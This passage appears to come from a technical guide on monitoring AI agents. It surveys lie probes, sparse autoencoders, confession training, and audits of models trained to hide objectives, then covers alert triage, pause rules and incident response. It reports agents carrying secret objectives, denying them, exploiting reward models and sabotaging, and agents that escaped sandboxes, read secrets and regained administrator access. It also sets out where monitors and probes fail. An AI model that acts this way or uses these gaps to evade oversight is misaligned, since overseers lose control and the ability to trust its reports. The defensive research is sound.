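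Operators don't need choice tests when an agent's preference openly violates the stated criterion. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) uses a task in which an agent has secret instructions to book only American Airlines flights, although they cost far more than others. A program that compares fares could detect this preference from a single booking.

### Probes on activations

Inside a language model, each token passes through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for it, called activations. A linear probe, the simplest kind, turns such a list h into a score between 0 and 1:

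score = σ(w · h + b).

Here w contains one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ maps any value to the range from 0 to 1. To build a probe for false statements, researchers run the model on statements labelled true or false, save the activations, and adjust w and b until the scores separate the two groups. They then use innocent examples to set a threshold, as they would for a monitor.

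A lie probe can miss unreported optimisation, because an agent can leave something out of its report without saying anything false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a follow-up question. After each tool call, software asks the agent "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and fills in the answer "No" for it. The software then repeats the question with the answer "Yes" and compares the probe's scores for the two answers. If the agent has just worked on a side task, "No" is a lie, and the probe can respond to it even though the agent didn't choose that answer.

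Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on up to 152,980 labelled transcripts and tested them on agents with secret instructions to complete a side task. In the SHADE-Arena test environments, their best result was an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agents' actions. The gap was wider at a 1% false positive rate. With the largest Qwen model as the agent, the share of steps flagged after the side task began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher for a probe than for a monitor running the open model Kimi K3.

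This comparison may favour the probes, because the secret instructions were part of the agent's input and could affect its activations, but the text monitors couldn't see them. The false positive rate is per step, not per run. At a rate of 1%, the company's 118,000 actions a day would produce about 1,180 false alarms daily, so its engineers would have to combine the scores within each run or accept lower recall.

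AUROC alone can lead operators to overestimate how many bad runs a probe will catch when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by agents. The probe caught 56.8% of the bad runs with a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% with a threshold that flagged 1%.

### Objectives instilled by training

Researchers put these side tasks in the agents' instructions. An objective that a model acquired in training appears to be harder to detect. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares lie detection in models prompted to lie with lie detection in 13 models trained to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing scores 0.5.

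The researchers' two kinds of probe had median scores of 0.85 and 0.81 on prompted lies, but 0.52 and 0.65 on trained lies. A monitor that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later got much better results on seven of these models and one of their own. They used more varied training data and probes that read several layers and many tokens at once. For five of the eight models, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. The median was 0.908, compared with 0.75 for each of the probes that Cooney and colleagues tested on trained lies. More varied data and better probes therefore seem to recover much of the loss, although the two studies did not use identical tests.

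Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a much simpler measure, which did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913. They asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. A model can deny an objective in its answer while still giving the truthful answer an unusually high probability.

Their eighth model shows that a probe can work in one context and fail in another. They trained the model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. When they asked about the goal in an enterprise conversation, the probe caught 94% of false denials at a 2% false positive rate, but in a free user's conversation it caught only 2%. The researchers suggest that the model adopts a different persona with free users, one that in some sense does not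 believe it has the goal. An operator who questions an agent outside the context that activates an objective could therefore be falsely reassured, even if the probe works well within that context.

### What a probe actually measures

A probe detects whatever pattern best separated its training examples, which may only correlate with the property its developers wanted to detect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) demonstrates this with probes meant to detect the true answer to a question. When a model answers honestly, the answer it gives is always the true one, so a probe trained only on honest contexts can learn to detect the answer the model is about to give instead of the true answer.

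When the model answered falsely, such probes had an AUROC near zero, meaning they ranked almost every pair of examples backwards. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts reached 1.000, so the information about what was true was still in the model. An operator who chose the wrong training examples could have concluded that it was gone.

The probe's labels mark whether statements are true, so they relate only indirectly to an agent's objective. Hollinsworth and colleagues say they don't aim to detect deceptive intent or statements that are true but misleading. If their probe flags a step in one of the company's runs, the agent's activations at that step resemble those that accompany known falsehoods. The agent might have followed a malicious instruction in a file, taken a shortcut it learned in training, or misunderstood its permissions. The engineers still need the transcript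 and independent records to find out which of these happened.

### Sparse autoencoders and unusual activations

A probe can look only for a property that someone chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead splits activations into a large number of features, many of which researchers can interpret. It approximates each activation list h as a weighted sum of feature directions dᵢ:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

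where each strength fᵢ is zero or positive and nearly all of them are zero. A common way to train it is to minimise

‖h − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then examine the text that activates each feature most strongly and label the feature accordingly, for example "criticism of government".

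These labels can suggest an objective to investigate. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) asked an automated investigator to find hidden behaviours they had trained into models. One model was biased against the regulation of AI. The investigator identified this bias in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat alone, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and regulation. Two methods that only gave the model unusual prompts succeeded in 15.

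Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit across all the models tested. Investigators may find a relevant feature and still not think of the right hypothesis. For example, one model wrote code that returned the expected answers to tests instead of solving the problem. The autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and never checked for this specific behaviour.

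Anomaly detection on activations needs neither labels nor interpretable features. Engineers could summarise each run's activations as 50 numbers and record their average μ and covariance matrix Σ (how much they vary, separately and together) over innocent runs. For a new run with summary h, they would compute

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

D² is the squared distance from the average, adjusted for ordinary variation. If the 50 numbers follow a normal distribution, D² averages 50 in runs without unreported optimisation and exceeds 76 in about 1% of them, or about 20 of the company's runs a day. A high value means only that the model processed something unusual, such as a file in another language. Like other baselines, this one misses any objective already present in the baseline runs.

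Comparing two versions of a model may be more informative. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study in which an agent compared activations before and after additional training, and identified the subject of that training significantly more accurately than prompt-based methods did. The company could do this after fine-tuning its own model, but the method needs both versions and reveals little about objectives already present in the earlier one.

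### Asking the model to disclose what it did

An agent's final report serves many purposes, and training may reward the agent for making its work look successful. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to separate honesty from those other aims. After a model answers, a system message asks for a second report, called a confession. The model lists the instructions and limits it should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and describes any uncertain judgements.

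During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated can therefore gain by admitting it. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "12" and "18" after the sentences without counting properly, then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

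OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations designed to induce misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and did not confess was 4.4%. That is a share of all cases, including those with no violation, so the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. If it broke them in half of all cases, it failed to confess about 9% of its violations. If it broke them in a tenth of cases, it failed to confess 44%.

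OpenAI says nearly all the misses happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confessions are therefore a poor check on honest errors, though they may be better at revealing deliberate shortcuts. Independent records can often reveal the honest errors. In another experiment, the researchers used the same weak judge to train the model's main answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate. The work was a small proof of concept, and OpenAI presents it as initial evidence.

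Li and colleagues used much less data to train a model to disclose hidden objectives. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was correct. They then gave it a secret objective alongside an ordinary task, told it to keep the objective confidential, and questioned it afterwards.

Before the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective. Afterwards, its answers identified whether it had one with an F1 score of 0.98 (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) and a false positive rate of at most 1%. The model also disclosed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task. It was just as likely as before to carry out the objective.

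Li and colleagues had the most success when they started with a multiple-choice question about secret objectives and then asked for details. Starting with open questions led to more denials. Questions about harm also worked less well, partly because booking an expensive flight is undesirable without being obviously harmful. The company should therefore ask its agents about actions outside the task specification, rather than whether they did anything dangerous.

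The secret objectives were in the model's instructions, so it only had to repeat something it had recently read. An objective acquired in training would not appear in those instructions. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) included models that Anthropic had trained to conceal information. Across five test settings, general honesty training raised the share of honest responses from 27% to 52%, and prompts that encouraged honesty raised it further to 65%.

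Wang and colleagues found individual lies harder to detect. Asking the model to judge its own statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and their best method raised this to 0.88. Probes and several other elaborate techniques did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning. A denial is weak evidence, but an admission gives operators something specific to check against the records.

### Audits of models with a known hidden objective

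Researchers can measure how well all these methods work by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking auditors who don't know it to find it. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, the hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, which score answers during training. According to Wang and colleagues, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 was first trained on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of the biases and to give false explanations when asked about the results. It also developed a more general tendency to do what reward models would score highly.

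Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams that audited the model found the objective. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and such a test is difficult to repeat with people because they can't do it again once they know the answer.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the teams with AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools for examining its activations. An agent working alone found the objective 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Access to the training data and the tools for examining activations was key to success. Anthropic had used this test while developing the agents, which may have inflated their scores.

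Sheshadri and colleagues expanded the method to 56 models with 14 behaviours. Each automated investigation ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right. A helper model wrote many varied prompts for the first three methods in the table.

| Tool the investigator had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, in which the model continues a plain document instead of a chat | 58.0% |
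| User sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in which the investigator writes the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from an automated behaviour test | 30.9% |
| Changes to activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools reads the model's activations. They probably work because they take the model out of the assistant role in which it learned to conceal the behaviour. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but behaved normally with everyone else. When it had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which showed the investigator where to look.

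The training method mattered at least as much as the tools. Investigators succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and were trained less strongly against confessing. The rate was 22.2% on models that had learned from examples and were trained more strongly against confessing, and no tool raised the rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat. The headline rate of 58% would therefore be a poor estimate of how often investigators would find a well-concealed objective.

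In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested an easier case. They gave a human auditor five models, three of which were trained to sabotage Anthropic but not trained to conceal it. The auditor classified all five correctly within two hours, using about 2,100 test transcripts produced by an automated agent.

The automated agent's reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged individual incriminating transcripts from the other two, but these were lost among thousands of others when it averaged the scores and wrote its summary. An operator who receives only an overall audit score should ask whether a person also read the worst transcripts.

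### Why planted objectives may be a poor guide

A planted objective can be unusually easy to find. Researchers usually add it by training the model briefly on a narrow subject, which changes a small and fairly readable part of the model's activations. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that objectives that emerge during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Auditors testing a model with a planted objective also know that it probably has a hidden objective, whereas an operator's model may have none or several weak ones.

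Some test models may not have a hidden objective in any useful sense. A model that learns to deny a behaviour might be producing a trained response without representing the denial as false, and a lie detector would then have nothing to detect. Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence of the supposed beliefs in most of the existing models they surveyed. They checked some of their own models with indirect tasks. For example, they trained a model to assume the user was a woman. It denied knowing the user's gender but used feminine forms when it translated the user's words into French.

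Researchers can prove that a model holds a hidden belief only by detecting it, so this check can include only beliefs that are detectable in at least one setting. It would exclude a belief that never appears in reasoning or behaviour, although such a belief would be the hardest for an operator to find.

Planted objectives can also be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, but a model that develops an objective by accident may have had no such training. The July agents discussed their aims openly in their chains of thought. Success rates on planted objectives are useful for comparing methods, but operators can't use them to estimate the probability of finding a natural one.

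### The dispute over outward behaviour

Some researchers think operators should concentrate on what agents do. Cooney and colleagues, who argue for lie detectors as one modest tool among many, acknowledge that operators need to prevent harmful behaviour whatever the model believes. They add that a model could have an undesirable goal without being aware of it, so even an honest model could not disclose it. The audits lend some support to focusing on behaviour, since the most successful tools in *AuditBench* worked through prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, notes that activation oracles, which describe activations in words, have not clearly improved the performance of automated auditors.

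The opposing argument is that operators see only a limited sample of a model's behaviour. One dangerous action may be a mistake that is unlikely to recur, but evidence that the model has a matching goal would be a reason to expect further attempts. Cooney and colleagues argue that the most dangerous kinds of misalignment may require a model to be aware of its goal in many contexts, so that it can coordinate its actions over time. In one earlier audit, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, auditors who could observe only behaviour failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

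Hollinsworth and colleagues showed that text can be insufficient for detecting a model's goal. They compared two models that denied having the same goal in the same words, although one of them did have it. No reader could tell the models apart from transcripts with the reasoning removed, but a probe could, with an AUROC of 0.995. However, the goals were planted, and Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

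For most unreported optimisation, outward behaviour and independent records are a better place to start than the model's internals. An operator can spot a copied table or an unexplained GPU job without any theory of the model's goals. Internal methods are more useful when an agent's actions are all permitted or have several plausible explanations, and when the chain of thought is missing or unreliable. Even then, an operator should use a probe to decide which runs to investigate, not to conclude that a model has or lacks an objective.

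### What different operators can do

An operator that runs an open-weights model, whose parameters anyone can download, can read the model's activations directly, but an operator that rents a model through an interface usually sees only text.

| Method | With open weights | Through a rented interface |
|---|---|---|
| Choice tests | Yes | Yes, if the supplier keeps the model version fixed |
| Probes and activation anomalies | Yes, with recalibration for each model | Only if the supplier runs them |
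| Sparse autoencoders | Yes, if one exists for the model or the operator trains one | Only if the supplier runs them |
| Text completion, user sampling and prefilling | Yes | Only where the interface permits them |
| Fine-tuning for disclosure | Yes | Only where the supplier offers fine-tuning |
| A separate request for a confession | Yes, but less reliable without suitable training | The same |

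Probes take little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. Hollinsworth and colleagues have released their training data and probes, so the company could start with those if it used one of the same open models. It would still need to calibrate the thresholds on its own benign runs. Cooney and colleagues found a calibration error in the released code of an earlier probe, and correcting it reduced the probe's recall at a 1% false positive rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

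As a partial substitute for probing the agent, a company that rents its model could replay the agent's transcripts through an open model and probe that instead. In *AgentDecept*, the researchers did this with transcripts from Google's Gemini, using the open model GLM-4.7-Flash. The activations would show how the open model processes the text, so this is closer to a second transcript monitor than to a probe of the agent itself.

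For anything else, a renter depends on the developer and can ask specific questions before signing a contract:

- Has the developer audited this version for hidden objectives, and what share of planted objectives did the same auditors find?
- Did people read the most suspicious transcripts from the audit, or only summaries and averages?
- Does the developer run probes on customers' traffic? If so, what is their recall at a stated false positive rate per run, and will customers receive the alerts with run identifiers?
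- Has the developer trained the model to confess, and how often does it fail to confess when it has broken an instruction?
- Will the developer announce model changes in advance, so that customers can repeat their choice tests?

A developer may refuse to give details that would help someone evade its probes, but it could still report aggregate error rates or let an independent auditor check them. The company can also send the developer transcripts of suspicious runs and ask it to examine the model's activations on them. The developer is more likely to give a useful answer if the engineers can name the action that worries them and the innocent explanations they have already ruled out.

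## Reviewing alerts and stopping runs

Statistical tests, monitor models and probes produce alerts. At the imaginary company, a small team of engineers has to find out which alerts are correct and decide whether to stop the flagged runs. Bad runs are probably rare, so the team will spend most of its review time on false alarms.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose one run in 1,000 is bad, or two of the company's 2,000 daily runs. The monitor has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, which matches METR's average for monitors that could read GPT-5's reasoning. On an average day it flags 1.6 bad runs and about 100 innocent ones. If b is the share of runs that are bad, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

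precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F) = 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.04995) ≈ 1.6%.

Reviewing the alerts would take about 17 hours a day at ten minutes each, which is full-time work for two engineers. A stricter threshold greatly reduces this work, but the benefit depends on how much recall falls.

| | False positive rate 5%, recall 80% | False positive rate 0.1%, recall 80% | False positive rate 0.1%, recall 30% |
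|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts a day | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| False alerts a day | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Precision | 1.6% | 44% | 23% |
| Daily review time | 17 hours | 36 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Bad runs missed a day | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Recall usually falls when operators tighten the threshold, because the scores of bad and innocent runs overlap. A bad run with a plausible explanation for each step may score no higher than an innocent run that does something unusual, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging the innocent run also misses the bad one. The probe in *AgentDecept* lost two-thirds of its recall when its threshold moved from flagging 2% of neutral turns to 1%. The 30% in the last column is invented, but a fall of that size would not be surprising.

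Nobody at the company knows the true share of bad runs either. With the 5% false positive rate, precision would be about 14% if one run in 100 were bad and 0.16% if one in 10,000 were. To remove false alerts without losing true ones, the engineers need more evidence about each flagged run.

### Staged review

Gathering that evidence for every run would take a lot of resources, so operators can do it in stages. A filter that uses little compute checks every run, a stronger monitor checks the runs the filter flags, and a person reviews those that are still flagged.

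Suppose the company's filter flags 95% of bad runs and 10% of innocent ones. It then sends 1.9 bad runs and about 200 innocent ones a day to the stronger monitor. If that monitor flags 90% of those bad runs and 2% of the innocent ones, the engineers receive about six alerts a day, with a precision of about 30%, and need just under an hour to review them.

The 2% is probably an underestimate, because the innocent runs that reach the second stage already look suspicious. If the stronger monitor flagged 20% of them, the engineers would have about 42 alerts and seven hours of work. They should measure the stronger monitor's false positive rate on innocent runs that the filter has flagged, not on ordinary runs. They should also set the filter's threshold low, because no later stage will catch a bad run that the filter clears.

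OpenAI's system has four layers, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Probes on the model's activations do the first screening. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events and can examine the evidence by running code in an isolated environment. For sensitive work, a further layer compares the transcript with network logs, system measurements and earlier incidents before anyone is called. Separate investigators look for security incidents that need intervention and for behaviour that only merits research. The company could separate the two in the same way, so that an exaggerated report doesn't wake an engineer at night.

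OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. If the imaginary company's runs cost $2 each on average, monitoring them at that rate would cost $800 a day.

NDTV Profit reports that the version of OpenAI's monitoring system for selected outside customers does not routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. Where it supports automatic intervention, it can pause a conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

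An engineer reviewing an alert needs the task specification, the final report and records that the agent did not write. For example, a monitor might flag a nightly dependency update because the run opened a file of passwords that the specification doesn't mention. If the operating system's record shows that the test program opens the file in every run, the engineer can clear the alert in a few minutes and add the file to the specification. If the record shows that the agent opened the file with a separate command, the engineer needs to find out where the passwords went.

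### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

Snowflake, a cloud data company, has published one of the few counts of what reviewers find when they investigate such alerts. Its detector reconstructs the order of an agent's objectives, decisions and actions, and triages sessions before judging them more carefully. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions from inside the company.

| Verdict | Sessions | Share |
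|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was therefore between 3.4% and 8.0%, depending on how the 28 unresolved sessions turn out. Most of the authorised work looked like an attack because it used similar techniques, for example to check permissions, troubleshoot an environment or review security defences. Snowflake found that neither the technique nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for knowing who had asked for the work and what they had authorised.

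These are a vendor's own figures, and the detector looks mainly for people who misuse agents, not for agents that misbehave. Some confirmed cases involved agents that went beyond the apparent scope of a request, but Snowflake does not say how many. It also warns that the figures do not represent accuracy in production. Reviewers saw only the sessions the detector selected, so the count does not include bad sessions it missed. Without the number of unflagged sessions, readers cannot calculate a false positive rate.

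Snowflake elsewhere mentions 98.2% accuracy for fast decision models that it plans to use. Accuracy is a poor measure when bad runs are rare. At the imaginary company, a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

Some of Snowflake's procedures are worth copying whatever its precision. Reviewers must give a reason for every verdict, and nobody can overwrite an earlier one. If engineers clear the same alert twenty times for the same reason, they can then correct the task specification or write an exact rule for that case. Missing inputs and unreadable model responses stay visible as failures and don't count as harmless sessions.

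A company that trains its own agents should be more careful about using a monitor's verdicts in training, because this can teach a model to hide misconduct in its reasoning. For this reason, OpenAI leaves a training sample's reward unchanged when a monitor flags the sample, NDTV Profit reports.

### Reading runs that nobody flagged

Reviewing alerts can't reveal what the monitors miss. For that, the engineers have to read some unflagged runs, chosen at random. This is a very inefficient way to find rare cases. If they read 1% of all runs, or 20 a day, the chance of meeting at least one of the day's two bad runs is

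1 − (1,980 × 1,979) / (2,000 × 1,999) ≈ 2%.

The engineers are even less likely to find a bad run if they sample only unflagged runs, because the monitor has already flagged most of the bad ones. With a recall of 80%, the monitor misses an average of 0.4 bad runs a day, among about 1,900 unflagged runs. The engineers would find one about every eight months if they read for more than three hours a day.

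Random review is much better at finding common problems that the monitor has not been told to look for. If one run in 20 had some unreported side effect, a day's sample of 20 would include at least one such run 64% of the time. If the engineers read 600 unflagged runs in a month and find no problems, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.5% (3/600) are bad. There could still be nearly ten bad runs a day, and the estimate assumes that the engineers recognise a bad run when they read one.

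Much of this reading can be automated. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity its probes clear to the next layer. The company could do the same with the 1,800 runs a day that its filter clears, which would send 90 more runs a day to the stronger monitor. The engineers could then focus their own reading on runs with access to customer data, as long as they record each run's chance of selection and correct for it in their estimates.

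### Who may stop what

An engineer who suspects a problem with a run should already know who is allowed to stop it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began to document who can pause or end activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. It is also defining which behaviour requires escalation, including trying to get round a boundary, coordinating between runs without authorisation and bypassing another organisation's security controls.

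The company could start with rules like these:

| What the alert indicates | Default response | Who can order a wider stop | Who approves the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high monitor score, with effects only in the run's own workspace | The run continues, but software holds its output for review | Any engineer | The reviewer |
| A forbidden route after a refusal, a new access right or an unlisted destination | Software pauses the run and its subagents | Any engineer | The task's owner |
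| The same serious alert in three runs of one task type | Software pauses all runs of that type | The engineer on call | The task's owner, after correcting the cause |
| Altered records, or messages between unrelated runs | Software pauses every run that can reach the affected service | The engineer on call | The head of engineering and a security specialist |

The rules make it easier to stop runs than to restart them. A junior engineer can pause a run without permission, and a mistaken pause usually delays work by a few hours. A mistaken restart can be much worse, as OpenAI found in July when agents reached the internet the day after testing resumed.

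Alert severity should depend on what the agent tried to do, even if it gained nothing useful. After a September incident in which an agent reached an outside chatbot, OpenAI looked for similar cases and found that its monitoring had not given all of them the expected severity. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, some assessments had taken an agent's failure to get the information it wanted as a sign that it had not reached the outside service, but the requests had left the isolated environment.

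### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, the responders to the port sweep on 27 June would have needed evidence that the alert was false to let the run continue, and identifying the test that caused it would not have been enough.

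OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces concerning activity. Responders have a separate 30-minute target for pausing the workload, which starts when they are paged, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Up to an hour could therefore pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause, even if everyone meets the targets. More recently, high-priority alerts have typically reached staff within 15 minutes, according to NDTV Profit, and some critical alerts now pause the workload automatically.

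The rule did not prevent a delay of two and a half hours in the September incident a month later. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that staff expected the run to stop automatically and, when it didn't, were confused about whether they should stop it. Automatic and human responses can undermine each other in this way, because people may assume that a run has passed the automatic checks if it is still going. An alert should therefore show whether the software tried to stop the run and whether the run has actually stopped.

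A half-hour deadline suits long runs better than short ones. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's new system, in a replay of the July incident, raised an alert more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. Half an hour of review would have used up little of that warning. But the company's nightly update must end within 90 minutes of starting and may finish sooner. For short runs with dangerous permissions, the company should pause first and review afterwards, especially if nobody is on duty at night.

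### False stops and delay

The decision to pause depends on precision as well as on the possible harm. Let p be the probability that an alert is true, h the expected harm from each hour that a bad run continues, and c the cost of each hour that an innocent run stands idle. Pausing during the review is worthwhile if

p × h > (1 − p) × c.

With a precision of 1.6%, h has to be more than about 62 times c, but with a precision of 44%, it only has to be more than about 1.25 times c. If an hour's delay to the company's sales load costs $40, the less precise monitor should pause the load only if a bad run would do more than about $2,500 of harm an hour. For the more precise monitor, the threshold is about $50. These calculations assume that harm is steady, but a run may do most of its damage in one minute.

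OpenAI's incident timeline for 19 July shows that the alert arrived at 12:03. Responders had not yet stopped any runs when agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43 and gained full control of an underlying server at 15:59. If staff had taken the full hour that the new targets allow, they would have paused the runs at 13:03, before the agents read the secrets. This assumes that someone would have rated the alert as severe and that the pause would have worked.

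False stops are less dramatic but far more frequent. If Snowflake had stopped all 610 flagged sessions, it would have interrupted 561 pieces of authorised work to stop 21 confirmed cases, or about 27 for each confirmed case. Some of that work was defensive security review, so stopping it could have left a weakness open for longer. At the imaginary company, a false alert might pause the sales load at 02:20, and an engineer might not clear it until 08:00. The sales team would start the day with old figures. If this happened every week, someone would probably ask for an exemption from the rule.

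Pausing a run is less disruptive than ending it, because an engineer can let it continue where it left off if nothing is wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a long session and alert the user, who then decides whether to continue. Background tasks need some preparation before they can be paused safely. The sales load should write its records in complete batches, so that a pause never leaves a table half updated, and time spent paused shouldn't count towards the run's expiry.

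Large stops can be very expensive even when they are justified. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks in the summer, and said that securing its research systems had brought great cost and delay. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports outside estimates of $4 million to $15 million for the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack alone. Staff who can only stop everything at once will hesitate to stop anything, so narrower controls improve safety as well as convenience.

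### Halting every run of one kind

If three update runs try the same forbidden route, the engineers need to stop all current update runs and prevent new ones from starting. They can do this only if each run is labelled with its task type, model and parent request. After the July incident, OpenAI began developing tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent type or task.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central service called Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

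1. A research job receives an identifier from Control Room when it starts.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier, and Control Room denies the job's later requests.

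The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the engine temporarily stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. In that time, one of the company's runs, at 59 actions in 40 minutes, would have time for about one more action. The design doesn't rely on the job's own code to obey a stop instruction, which matters because that code changes often and varies from job to job. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system.

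If Control Room fails, the engine denies all requests. This prevents a run from escaping control by disabling the service, but any fault in the service would also stop every job. The company could accept such stoppages for overnight updates and keep a manual procedure for the few tasks its customers depend on.

When Control Room cuts off a model, the underlying process may continue without further model output, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. For example, a program that an agent has already started could keep copying a customer table. The company therefore also has to withdraw the run's credentials and end its programs from outside the sandbox. CIOL adds that a person or system still has to decide to stop a job, and that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many stops followed false alerts.

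### Preserving evidence and restarting

Responders can destroy evidence while they repair damage. OpenAI's rebuild of Artifactory in early July cleared the agents' message board as a side effect, although the company had preserved the old storage.

Leaving everything in place is risky too. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found security keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. The company's engineers should therefore copy the evidence before they clean up, in roughly this order:

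1. Pause the affected runs, cut off their access to the model and withdraw their credentials.
2. Copy their workspaces, and any shared files they changed, to storage that no agent can reach.
3. Save the transcripts, gateway and network records, task specification and exact model version, so that routine deletion doesn't remove them.
4. Search the records for other runs that used the same route, files or credentials.
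5. Replace every password and key that the runs could have read, and remove whatever they left behind.

The fourth step can take longer than expected. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the July models' family by 23 July, then found another copy in use six days later.

Before restarting a run, the engineers should be able to explain both the behaviour and the flaw that made it possible. They should also test the new limits by trying the forbidden route themselves. After its September incident, OpenAI decided to keep its most capable models paused until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own system again to look for other gaps. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider. OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved in the incident.

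Engineers can resume a paused run if they find no problem with it. Otherwise, they should start a fresh run, because the old transcript still contains the plan that caused the problem, and watch the new run from beginning to end. If it goes well, they can allow ten more the next night and then restore the whole task type, with a lower threshold for automatic pauses during the first week.

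## Measuring how much the monitoring would catch

Before the company's engineers restore a task after an incident, they should know how likely they are to catch the same behaviour if it recurs. That likelihood depends only partly on the monitor's recall, because bad runs can also be missed before the monitor reads them or after it flags them.

### Detection as a chain

Suppose the company's monitors read 95% of bad runs and flag 80% of the ones they read. Later filters keep 90% of those flags, and reviewers escalate 85% of the bad runs that reach them, which means they pass the run on for action. The share of bad runs that the company catches is then

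0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 58%.

The table follows 1,000 bad runs through the four steps.

| Step | Rate | Bad runs remaining | Bad runs lost | Overall rate if this step were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor reads the run | 95% | 950 | 50 | 61% |
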